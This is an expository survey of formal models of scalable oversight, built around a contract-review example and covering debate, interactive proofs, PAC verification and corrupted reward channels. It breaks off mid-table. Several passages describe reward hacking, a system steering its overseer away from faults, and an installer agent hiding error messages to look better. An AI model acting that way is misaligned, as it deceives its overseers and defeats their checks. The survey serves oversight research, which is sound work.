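# Formal models of scalable oversight: which difficulties have been stated precisely and which remain open

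## What a precise statement of the oversight problem has to specify

Scalable oversight is the problem of training and checking AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully judge. The usual ways of getting a language model to behave as people want depend on human judgments. A person compares two answers or marks one as acceptable, and training reinforces the answers that person approves. When the work is too long or too difficult for that person, the judgment becomes unreliable, and so does any training or checking based on it. Researchers have proposed a number of remedies since 2016. Some researchers have used learning theory and theoretical computer science to try to state the problem precisely enough to prove when it has a solution.

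One example of the oversight problem is a lawyer who must say whether an AI-written contract of 1,000 clauses is sound but has time to read only 20 of them. The numbers are illustrative, but the example comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The paper uses laws and contracts because misplaced commas in them have cost companies and governments millions, and having an expert read a whole document is far too expensive for one training label.

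If a single clause is faulty and the lawyer picks her 20 at random, she finds it with probability 2 per cent. Her chances seem about as poor with real contracts. *CUAD* (2021) is a collection of 510 contracts in which experts marked 41 kinds of clause that deserve a lawyer's attention. The passages of any one kind make up about 0.25 per cent of a contract on average. If the same share of clauses had a given kind of problem, two or three of the 1,000 would have it, and a random 20 would miss all of them about 95 per cent of the time.

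### Two meanings of the term

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used it fairly narrowly. The paper sorts accidents by what went wrong in the design, and scalable oversight covers cases where the designer knows the correct objective, or can at least consult someone who does, but cannot practically do so often. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside lost phones. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but asking them all day would be a burden. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from substitutes that are easy to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible.

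"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a formal version of the problem. A reinforcement learner acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is scored on all of them. The first experiment the paper suggested was to show the reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes and test whether the system still learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward. This setting assumes that the overseer, the person or trusted system that gives the feedback, correctly judges every episode they check.

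That assumption has since dropped out of common usage. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", including systems that try to mislead their supervisors. The paper's experiment covers both meanings. In one half, participants lacked time, because they had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In the other half, they lacked the knowledge to answer specialised exam questions. With help from an unreliable chatbot, participants beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points.

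The distinction between lacking time and lacking ability matters because more time does not always make up for a lack of ability. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people looking for errors in machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical ones, even with no time limit. They therefore class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, and the inability to evaluate difficult work as a fundamental limit of training on human feedback. Other definitions do not separate the two. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, refers to behaviour beyond people's ability to "efficiently judge", where "efficiently" covers both a lawyer who lacks the time and a lawyer who lacks the expertise.

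### Six things to fix

Nobody can prove that an oversight method works without first precisely specifying six things.

| Item | What it settles | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Target function | Which answer is right for each input | "Sound" if a careful expert would pass every clause, otherwise "unsound" |
| Learner | What adapts, which rules it considers, whose side it is on | A model that gives a verdict on each new contract |
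| Overseer's limits | What the overseer could judge if asked | Any single clause, correctly |
| Feedback channel | What the overseer sees and reports, how often, with what errors | She reads a clause and reports "pass" or "fail", without error |
| Budget | How much feedback there is | 20 clauses per contract |
| Measure of success | What counts as working | A small chance of passing an unsound contract |

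Let g(c) be 1 if the lawyer would pass clause c and 0 if she would not. The target function is f(x) = g(c₁) × g(c₂) × … × g(c₁₀₀₀), where c₁ to c₁₀₀₀ are the clauses of contract x. The lawyer can compute g for any clause, but she can do so only 20 times, so she cannot compute f, which takes 1,000 evaluations.

Small changes to the table produce different problems. Suppose the lawyer only has to tell flawless contracts from those with at least 50 faulty clauses. Her 20 random readings now expose a bad contract about 65 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, because the new target does not hinge on any single clause. (The stories about commas suggest that real contracts are mostly of the first kind.)

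The feedback channel can also change while the target stays the same. If the overseer reads only a one-line summary of each clause, two contracts with identical summaries but different clauses will always get identical feedback. The target is then no longer identifiable, meaning that even unlimited feedback could not distinguish it from the alternatives, so a bigger feedback budget does not help. A bigger budget also does not help if the faulty clause contains a pricing formula that the overseer does not understand, but that problem comes from her own limits, and showing her the full clause would not solve it.

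A budget of 20 readings for each of 1,000 contracts comes to 20,000 readings, which the lawyer can use in different ways. If she spreads them evenly, she sees a small part of every contract but has no complete labels. She could instead use the same hours to read 20 contracts from end to end. She would then have 20 complete and correct labels and no information about the other 980 contracts, as in the case of the cleaning robot.

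The statement must also specify who chooses the 20 clauses. Amodei and colleagues distinguish a learner that sees its reward at random moments from one that can request it where it would learn most. If the system makes the choice, a cooperative one that can identify where it is likely to be wrong would send the lawyer to those clauses, while one that optimizes for getting its contract approved would send her elsewhere. A guarantee that assumes a cooperative system therefore gives no assurance about one that optimizes for approval.

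A precise statement also has to specify how success is measured. A model that is right about 99 contracts in 100 may be good enough for a firm that handles thousands of small leases, but its errors may ruin a firm that signs a single merger. UK AISI makes the same point about online training, where the available guarantees bound the average error but do not rule out individual errors.

Published models often leave one of these entries vague. Casper and colleagues write the standard model of human feedback as a function of the person, the example that the person sees, and random noise. They point out that the formula does not cover examples that people produce themselves in conversation with the model, as they often do.

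### Teaching and checking

Even a complete table does not specify what the feedback is for. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) separate two questions that the phrase "scalable oversight" covers: how to design a training process that teaches a model the target function, and how to check that a trained model is computing it. In their view, the literature has worked almost entirely on the second question. Most of the formal work treats checking as certifying one answer at a time.

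Training on the verdicts of a good check may not be enough, because the number of mistakes a model makes also depends on how much it learns from each one. Suppose that every contract from a certain supplier has 1,000 clauses, that exactly one is faulty, always in the same position, and that the model has to name the position. The lawyer can check an answer without error by reading the one clause the model named. But a "no" rules out only one of the 1,000 positions, so a model that works through them can be wrong 999 times before it is right, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes. If the lawyer also gave the correct position whenever the model was wrong, the model would make at most one mistake, even though the target and the check would be the same.

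Lechner and colleagues make this point about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Even if the rules guarantee that the side with the right answer has a winning strategy, training may not find it, especially when the systems do not know the judge's standard in advance and see only who won. They construct a case in which a debater keeps winning with a wrong answer.

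Lechner and colleagues also put learning first because they doubt an assumption that formal work on oversight usually makes, that the AI system can solve problems of higher computational complexity than people can. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of such problems, and they expect an AI system's real advantage to lie in facts about the world that it has learned and people have not. That seems right about worst cases, but the lawyer's difficulty doesn't depend on a higher complexity class, since she could do the whole job herself with fifty times the hours.

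### Learning theory in one example

Learning theory begins with a hypothesis class, the set of rules the learner will consider. Suppose a firm judges contracts by one of 1,024 possible checklists. The learner has all 1,024 but does not know which one the firm uses.

Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. A checklist that errs on more than a fraction ε of contracts agrees with m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Summing this bound over N checklists shows that after (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every checklist that fits all the labels has an error rate of at most ε. For N = 1,024 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 199 contracts. This textbook calculation assumes that the labels are available. One label for our contract takes 1,000 readings, so 199 labels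 take 199,000, and a lawyer who stops at 20 readings per contract cannot certify even one contract as sound.

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, in whatever order is worst for the learner. The learner predicts the verdict on each example and then sees the true one. If it always predicts the majority verdict of the checklists that match every true verdict so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Starting from 1,024 checklists, it therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the sequence. This limit on the number of mistakes that any sequence can force is called a mistake bound. The bound does not identify which answers are wrong, so successful teaching does not provide a way to check individual answers either.

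All this assumes the realisable case, in which some checklist agrees with all the feedback. A tired partner may depart from the firm's checklist, and Lechner and colleagues call a round with such feedback misspecified. When no checklist agrees with all the feedback, a common measure is regret, the learner's loss minus the loss of the best single checklist in hindsight. A learner that was wrong on 60 contracts when the best checklist would have been wrong on 45 has a regret of 15.

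### Interactive proofs in one example

The theory of interactive proofs addresses the checking side. In an interactive proof, a powerful, untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) states the two requirements. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct claim. Soundness means no cheating prover can convince the verifier of an incorrect claim, except with small probability.

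In this example, the AI system is the prover, the lawyer is the verifier, and the claim is "this contract contains a faulty clause". The prover names a clause, say clause 612, and the lawyer reads only that clause before accepting or rejecting the claim. The protocol is complete because, if the claim is true, the prover can always name a faulty clause. It is sound because, if the claim is false, the lawyer will find nothing wrong with any clause the prover names and will reject the claim.

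The prover can't prove the opposite claim, that every clause is sound, by pointing to a single clause. The lawyer can still read 20 clauses at random, but she will miss a single bad clause 98 per cent of the time, and the protocol of Guan and colleagues tolerates an error of at most one third. The same obstacle arises more generally. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol with a single prover can handle every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on each of the black box's answers, the verifier has to check them all. Debate avoids this obstacle by adding a second prover who gains from naming the bad clause.

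The black box in that result is an oracle, which answers queries without revealing how. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle takes a string of fixed length, here a clause, and returns one bit. It stands for human judgement, and also for search results or sensor readings. Provers and verifier may both query it, but an AI system does so by predicting what a person would say, while a verifier query requires asking a real person. The number of verifier queries, q, therefore measures the human effort the protocol requires, and for our lawyer q = 20.

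The oracle's answers are correct by definition, which is a strong assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat answers that vary at random, but they say a key limitation is that the AI system must lay out its reasoning in a form that humans could have judged through careful and perhaps very long analysis. The model therefore fits the lawyer who lacks time, but not one who would misjudge a clause even while reading it. It also doesn't fit fuzzy tasks, where there may be no correct verdict for the oracle to return.

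### What the theory is for

The UK government's AI Security Institute has the most explicit plan for using such models. Its alignment team starts from a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe, and looks for steps that nobody can yet defend. It expects many of these gaps to become well-defined problems in existing fields. The institute can then pay complexity theorists or game theorists who have never worked on alignment to solve them in parallel, and none of them has to master the whole argument. It thinks the problems already listed are enough for ten times as many theorists as now work in the area.

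There is also hope that the right definition will itself help solve the problem. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* cites entropy as the precedent, since information theory became far more tractable once entropy had a mathematical form.

UK AISI has in mind theorems it calls asymptotic guarantees, which would prove that a system will meet some specification given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. It places them between experiments on current models, which may be too weak as evidence about later ones, and full formal verification, which may be out of reach. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises UK AISI's Alignment Project, argues for proofs on different grounds, saying they suit problems where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. Training applies such pressure because it searches for whatever scores well, including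 behaviour that exploits gaps in the scoring. The institute admits that it is far from having a safety case based on asymptotic guarantees.

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* instead takes as its typical case an AI system that performs a great many actions. A person could understand any one of them with enough work, but nobody will do that work for all of them. For example, a reviewer of a proposed code change could trace every test the system ran and every line it touched, but usually has only an hour. Oversight is then a matter of degree, and a technique is useful if it gives better judgements for the same human time. The useful questions become empirical. How fast does the quality of an audit for hidden backdoors improve with the hours spent on it? Will larger models learn from fewer labels, so that more effort can go into each one? Is the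 problem that there are too few reviews, or that they arrive too late?

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap between overseer and system.

The essay concedes that its distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, where understanding a single action would take more resources than the whole project has. Its case depends on the guess that much of the danger comes earlier, from systems not much more capable than people. If so, measurement can be very useful, because someone can still establish the right answer and count the errors. Once no one can do that, extrapolating from earlier measurements requires an argument for why the trend should continue.

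The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds. A reply under the essay calls doubly-efficient debate the purest quantitative case, and its parameter q is a budget of human judgements. Neither camp has field experience to draw on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

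## When feedback is scarce or covers only small parts of an answer

A lawyer who never misjudges a clause can still give too little feedback, and there are separate formal models for four reasons this can happen. She may be unable to rate a long document all at once, or she may know only one area of law. She may show the system only one of several acceptable drafts, or have time to label only a few contracts.

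### Ratings for short passages only

Amodei and colleagues suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent sets goals for lower-level ones, as a possible route to scalable oversight. Yan and Lipton (2024) formalized this suggestion and proved theorems about it in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*.

In the model, a high-level policy chooses H_h goals one after another, and a low-level policy takes H_l steps towards each, so a complete output has H_h × H_l steps. In an essay, for example, the high-level policy picks the next argument and the low-level policy writes it out. People can give reliable feedback only on sequences of at most max(H_h, H_l) steps, so they can rate the outline or one written-out argument, but not the whole essay. Similarly, a lawyer who can rate 40 steps at a time could supervise the drafting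 of a 1,000-clause contract as 25 parts of 40 clauses. With a limit of L steps, two levels can cover at most L² steps, so a lawyer limited to 20 could supervise a contract of at most 400 clauses.

Suppose first that people give each step a numerical score between 0 and 1, and the output's value is the sum. A low-level policy that maximised only its own scores might write an excellent passage that makes the rest of the contract hard to complete well. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus of at least 2 × H_h × H_l for ending exactly at the goal. This is twice the highest score a whole output can earn. The high-level policy estimates each goal's value optimistically, as the average score so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and plans as if the low-level policy will reach every goal.

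The theorem bounds the total regret over K outputs by roughly the sum of the regrets within the parts, plus statistical noise. With a standard learner in each part, the total grows as √K, so quadrupling the number of outputs halves the average regret per output. The proof splits the loss from each part into points missed inside the part and later losses caused by the part ending in the wrong place. Those later losses are at most 2 × H_h × H_l times the probability of missing the goal, an amount the bonus already includes in the part's regret. The errors of the parts therefore add rather than multiply, and nobody has to rate the outline.

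The lawyer still has to read all 1,000 clauses of each contract, although in instalments, because the algorithm collects scores for every part of every output. The theorem removes the limit on length, but it doesn't help a lawyer who can read only 20 clauses in total.

Comparisons give a learner less information than scores. Suppose the high-level policy makes a single choice, between an arbitration section and a litigation section. In one possible world, any arbitration section is worth C points more than any litigation section, and in another the reverse is true. If the lawyer only ever compares two arbitration drafts or two litigation drafts, her answers are the same in both worlds, so they cannot identify the better section. A deterministic learner therefore makes the same choice in both worlds and loses C points in one of them, however many comparisons it receives.

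The lawyer then has to compare outlines as well, and her preference depends on how well she expects the system to write each part. Yan and Lipton analyse telling her to judge each outline either as the system would carry it out today or as if it carried out every part perfectly. The second instruction is easier to follow, because she need not track the system's current skill, but it biases her answers. With N_l comparisons of parts and N_h of outlines, the error falls as N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2) under the easier instruction and as N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2) under the harder one. Halving the N_l term therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons of parts under the easier instruction and four times as many under the harder one. These rates also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that noise in the comparisons follows a standard formula.

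Both versions need a hierarchy that someone supplies in advance, and every goal in it must be reachable with certainty from the point where the high-level policy sets it. Yan and Lipton defend relying on a supplied hierarchy by noting that people already know how to break essays and programs into parts. The guarantee only compares the system with the best policy that uses the given goals, so if the outline has no place for a termination clause, the system can meet the guarantee and still produce a contract without one. A learner can choose by trial among several candidate sets of goals, but how to learn good goals from limited feedback remains open.

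### Experts who can only rule things out

A model might have to say whether the single fault in each of a set of contracts concerns tax, employment, data protection or intellectual property. No single lawyer knows all four fields, but a tax lawyer can say whether the fault concerns tax. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such answers. For each question, they pick one specialist at random, who either confirms the correct answer or rules out one option.

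Let A be the model's accuracy and K the number of options. The model is wrong with probability 1 − A. Because the choice of specialist is random, a ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so it coincides with the model's wrong answer with probability 1/(K − 1). It never coincides with a right answer. The rate r at which the model picks the ruled-out option is therefore (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives

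A = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

If the specialists rule out one of four options on each of 300 questions and the model picked the ruled-out option on 30 of them, r is 0.1 and the estimated accuracy is 70 per cent.

The estimate is right on average but noisy because the formula multiplies every chance fluctuation in r by K − 1. Its variance with n ruled-out options is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for n full answers. In the example, the standard deviation is 5.2 percentage points, while 300 full answers would give 2.6. Matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out options, so matching 300 full answers in the example would take about 1,157. This factor is large when there are many options and the model's accuracy is low. With 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy, it is 71. Yin and colleagues had this problem with Japanese financial reports from 16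 industries. Even with 15 ruled-out options for every full answer, the standard deviation was about 16 points, against 7 for the full answers.

An occasional "yes" improves the estimate because it gives a full answer. With four options, 1,200 questions produce about 300 full answers and 900 ruled-out options. Combining the two estimates, weighted by the inverse of their variances, lowers the standard deviation in the example to 2.0 points, so the rejections are useful even when some full answers are available.

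The specialists don't choose which option to rule out, which matters because they would probably pick the most obviously wrong one. A decent model would almost never choose that option, so its estimated accuracy would be close to 100 per cent whatever its real accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the statistics without specialists, generating the ruled-out options from answer keys. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, they estimated GPT-5-nano's accuracy in three runs with 300 ruled-out options each. The estimates averaged 77 per cent, against 78 per cent on the full key, with a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. They also used the ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining model calls, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. The formula assumes that a cardiologist can be trusted to say "not cardiovascular"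 on a case beyond everyone's competence, which the experiments did not test.

### One correct answer out of several

The formula also applies only when exactly one option is right, whereas a contract usually has many acceptable drafts. A lawyer who supplies one draft gives no information about which others are acceptable. Supervised fine-tuning has the same limitation, because it trains a model on one good output per prompt.

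*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning when each input has up to ℓ correct answers and the learner succeeds by giving any one of them. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the learner must, with high probability, use a finite number of random examples to find a rule whose error rate is at most ε. The paper compares feedback that reveals the full set of correct answers, feedback that says only whether a proposed answer is correct, and demonstrations, which reveal one correct answer that someone else chose.

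Learning from demonstrations can fail even when there are only three possible answers. Suppose a clause has three standard wordings, A, B and C. One firm accepts B and C in every contract and never accepts A. Other firms always accept A, along with either B or C depending on the contract, and the learner doesn't know the pattern. If the demonstrator never happens to use A, the examples look the same for both types of firm. On contracts it has not seen, a learner that uses A with probability p errs with probability p at the first firm and, averaged over the possible patterns, with probability (1 − p)/2 at the others. For any p, at least one of these error rates is a third or more. Asking once whether A is acceptable would tell the learner which type of firm it is dealing with.

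The general theorem for a finite set of answers explains the failure. A class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the sets of answers shared by up to ℓ + 1 of the standards that the learner considers possible are learnable from full sets. The "only if" half holds because a demonstration that several standards accept doesn't reveal which of them applies, so a successful learner has to satisfy all of them at once. In the example, the answers shared by the two types of firm are B or C in an arbitrary pattern, which can't be predicted from a sample. Intersections of up to ℓ + 1 standards are enough because each standard accepts at most ℓ answers. If a group of standards has no answer in common, we can pick any one of them and, for each answer it accepts, add another from the group that rejects it. The resulting standards, at most ℓ + 1 in total, also have no answer in common.

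Even where demonstrations work, a learner can need many of them. Hanneke and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations are enough to reach error ε when each input has ℓ correct answers. Some classes need that many, although 1/ε full sets would be enough. In the worst case, with three correct answers per input, halving the error takes eight times as many demonstrations but only twice as many full sets. Hanneke and colleagues also cite a result by Joshi and colleagues that for a finite class of standards the number of demonstrations grows only as 1/ε and with the logarithm of the size of the class.

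A lawyer's time is therefore not always best spent providing more examples, because checking the system's own proposals can teach it things that no number of model contracts would. With a finite set of possible answers, yes-or-no feedback makes exactly the same classes learnable as full sets do. However, the bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, so it is small when choosing among three wordings but too large to be useful for whole contracts.

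### Checking with few labels

Since a complete label for one contract requires 1,000 readings, a firm might let a supplier with more data do the learning and use its own few labels to check the result.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues call this PAC verification in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). The supplier is the prover and the firm is the verifier. L(h) is the error rate of a rule h, and L(H) is the lowest error rate that the class H of rules allows. Completeness here means that an honest prover can lead the verifier to a rule with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a rule whose error rate exceeds this bound, except with small probability.

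In the realisable case, where some rule in the class makes no errors, checking is easy. Suppose the supplier offers a rule that it claims is flawless, and the firm tries it on 59 labelled contracts. A rule that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of contracts passes with probability below 5 per cent, no matter how many rules the supplier had to choose from. Learning does depend on that number. For 2^1000 possible checklists, the textbook bound asks for almost 14,000 labelled contracts at the same accuracy and confidence. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a test that also accepts nearly flawless rules. It takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, while learning takes at least on the order of d/ε, where the VC dimension d measures how rich the class is and has no upper limit. (The 59 labels still cost the firm 59,000 clause readings.)

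Checking the supplier's rule is harder when no rule in the class is perfect. If the rule is wrong on 15 per cent of contracts, the firm can measure that error rate, but it can't tell whether another rule would be wrong on only 2 per cent. The supplier has to convince the firm that no other rule in the class is much better.

For simple classes, there is short evidence of this. Suppose every rule in the class flags contracts above some cut-off value, and the supplier points out that 10 per cent of contracts are worth less than £1 million and are unsound, while another 10 per cent are worth more and are sound. A cut-off of £1 million or higher misses the small unsound contracts, and a lower cut-off flags the large sound contracts. Every cut-off is therefore wrong on at least 10 per cent of contracts, and the firm can confirm this by estimating the two frequencies. If the supplier's rule has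 an error rate of 12 per cent, no other cut-off can have an error rate more than two percentage points lower.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend such certificates to a richer class made of many thresholds. With a single message from the prover, checking requires far fewer labels than learning, roughly the square root of the number needed to estimate the best achievable error without help. For functions that are sums of a few simple periodic patterns, the prover must request the labels of inputs it selects, but the verifier needs only the labels of random inputs. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds more classes of Boolean functions for which checking takes fewer resources than learning.

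However, checking does not always take fewer labels than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which it takes as many, up to a logarithmic factor. A firm that wants to rely on a supplier has to know whether checking would take fewer labels in its case, and nobody has shown whether it would for the rules inside a language model.

### Sound clauses, unsound contract

All of these methods work on the contract only if correct judgements of the parts add up to a correct judgement of the whole. Suppose clause 14 caps the supplier's liability at £1 million, and clause 730 makes the supplier pay every loss from a data breach, whatever the other clauses say. Both terms are common, and the lawyer would be right to pass either one. But the supplier wanted the cap mainly because of data breaches, and the cap doesn't apply to them. Every clause gets a 1, so the product of all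 the verdicts is 1, even though the contract is unsound for the supplier.

In the hierarchical model, the score for a step can depend on everything drafted before it, so a lawyer scoring clause 730 could in principle mark it down because of what clause 14 says. But she would have to know what clause 14 says, and the limit on her reading counts only the steps she rates, not the earlier text she has to remember.

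The specialists do no better, because the liability lawyer and the data-protection lawyer can each truthfully say that nothing is wrong in their own field. No option is then correct, but the accuracy formula still gives the model credit. With K options, a random rejection hits the model's answer one time in K, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 1/K. A supplier's rule can likewise pass PAC verification if the firm built its labels from clause-by-clause verdicts, because the labels contain the same mistake.

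Judging pairs of clauses would catch this clash, but a contract of 1,000 clauses has 499,500 pairs. A random sample of 20 clauses includes both clause 14 and clause 730 only about 0.04 per cent of the time. Splitting the contract into parts helps only if whoever splits it already knows that these two clauses belong together.

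## When feedback reflects what the overseer sees and believes

A lawyer who approves clause 730 because she has forgotten clause 14 will make the same mistake when she rereads it. Careless errors vary from one reading to the next, so repeated readings can correct them. If she had a 10 per cent chance of misjudging any clause, independently at each reading, the majority verdict of five readings would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But the error rate stays at 10 per cent, even after a thousand readings, if she misjudges the same 10 per cent of clauses every time.

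Suppose the overseer never notices that an uncapped indemnity defeats a liability cap. She then gives the same verdicts whether this conflict would ruin her clients or they are insured and don't mind, so the target is not identifiable from her verdicts, however many she gives.

### A corrupted reward channel

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) turned this observation into a theorem. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function, which can differ from state to state, converts it into an observed reward. The agent learns only from observed rewards, but its regret is defined by the true ones. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, earning a high score while losing every race. In another, a household robot discovers that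 standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

The paper proves a no-free-lunch theorem for the case where any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same.

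For example, suppose a system drafts contracts for 100 clients in either a long or a short form, and the lawyer scores the long form 0.9 and the short form 0.2. If her scores are true, using the long form throughout earns 90 points. In the mirror world, the long form is really worth 0.1 and the short form 0.8, but she gives the same scores. For any mix of forms, the totals in the two worlds add up to 100. Compared with the best choice in each world, always using the long form loses nothing in the first and 70 points in the second. An even split loses 35 in each, and no policy loses less than 35 in both.

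Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a class that contains every corruption function has no connection between observed and true reward. They therefore add the assumptions that the designers can vouch for some states and that at most q of the others are corrupt. These assumptions are not enough, even if q is 2 and there are many good states. For example, ten states could have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Even an agent that knows all about the possible corruption has to settle in some state, say the one with observed reward 1. In one world consistent with its observations, that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state with observed reward 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, yet the agent loses 0.9 per step forever. Everitt and colleagues prove that this happens to a Bayesian agent, one that updates a prior over the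 possible worlds, for almost any prior.

Optimising less hard helps somewhat. If 100 states score well and at most two of them are corrupt, an agent that picks one of the 100 at random will pick a corrupt one at most 2 per cent of the time, but it also stops trying to find the best state.

A better escape changes the feedback channel. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts a state that overstates its own reward. Everitt and colleagues let the agent also receive reports about other states, and call this decoupled feedback. The true reward is then learnable if, for each state, either a trustworthy state or more than 2q states report on it. With at most q bad sources and at least 2q + 1 reports, the majority is right. A firm that suspects at most two of its reviewers would need five reports on every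 draft. (The theorem promises only that learning takes finite time. With ten states, ten actions and every state one step away, the bound in the proof is 400,000 steps.)

The semi-supervised reinforcement learning of Amodei and colleagues can provide such feedback, because a careful human evaluation can be about a situation other than the one the agent is in. But the majority argument assumes that corruption depends on where a report comes from, and that most sources are right about everything. This is reasonable for sensors, since a short circuit in the shower doesn't affect the kitchen. It is much less reasonable for five lawyers who trained at the same firm and all overlook the clash between clauses 14 and 730, because their majority verdict repeats the mistake. Everitt and colleagues themselves say that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

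### Bias in rare contexts

Errors that occur only in rare situations do less harm, but they still do some. Suppose the lawyer's verdicts may be inverted on 1 per cent of contracts, and nothing else indicates whether they are. By the mirror argument, the learner is then wrong on at least 0.5 per cent of all contracts in one of the two worlds, whatever the sample size.

When a context is rare but the feedback is unbiased, learning is slow, but each further round still helps. *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound for a learner that sees a context, picks one of |A| actions and observes an uncorrupted reward. In the hard case, one context appears with probability ε. The learner has to see it about |A|/2 times, which takes on the order of |A|/ε rounds. For 100 actions and a context that appears once in 100 rounds, that is about 5,000 rounds.

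Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, set out to combine rarity and bias. This working paper compares two worlds that differ only on a fraction α of contexts, where the better of two actions in one world is the worse in the other. Let γ be the value at stake there and ε the strength of the signal in each label. After n contexts, the expected loss in one of the worlds is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε).

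The proof adds up the information each label gives about which world it came from. Labels give none outside the rare contexts and at most κ each inside them. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, κ is about 0.08, and the bound is 11 per cent of γ after 1,000 contexts and practically zero after 10,000.

Gaikwad's bound vanishes with more data, so it cannot describe systematic error. It vanishes because the proof uses a different label rule from the one stated. Under the stated rule, labels on the rare contexts favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Suppose arbitration is better in the first world and litigation in the second. With ε = 0.1, labels favour arbitration 60 per cent of the time in both worlds. The worlds then cannot be told apart from the labels, and the loss in one of them stays at γ/2 or more however much data is collected. The proof, however,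 compares labels that favour arbitration 60 per cent of the time with labels that favour it 40 per cent of the time. That fits a lawyer who is right 60 per cent of the time in both worlds, so the theorem is about weak but truthful feedback.

The same goes for the paper's remedy, a flag that marks the rare contexts. The learner can then ask for labels only in those contexts and take a majority vote. In the example, reducing the expected loss to 1 per cent of γ takes about 230 labels, collected over some 23,000 contexts. If the labels were systematically wrong, the majority vote would be wrong too.

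### Rating what the log shows

Everitt and colleagues allow arbitrary corruption. In practice, an overseer's errors have structure because they depend on what she sees and what she infers from it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In their model, the AI system produces a sequence of states with a true value, or return, G. The person sees only an observation of the sequence, such as a log file. She assigns a probability to each sequence that might have occurred, and judges the observation by the expected return under that belief. When she compares two observations, the probability that she prefers one is a logistic function of the difference in their expected returns. At the standard setting, a difference of 1 point makes her choose the better-looking log 73 per cent of the time. With enough comparisons,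 a learner can infer these differences from how often she prefers each observation. If she saw everything, the differences would determine G up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. But a learner that wrongly assumes she sees everything ends up maximising how good its behaviour looks to her.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. The numbers here are invented. The agent has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install CUDA, a package that depends on it. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a failure with the error hidden is worth −4, because the user doesn't learn that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure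 and a 75 per cent chance that it never tried, so she assigns such a log an expected value of −1.

| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
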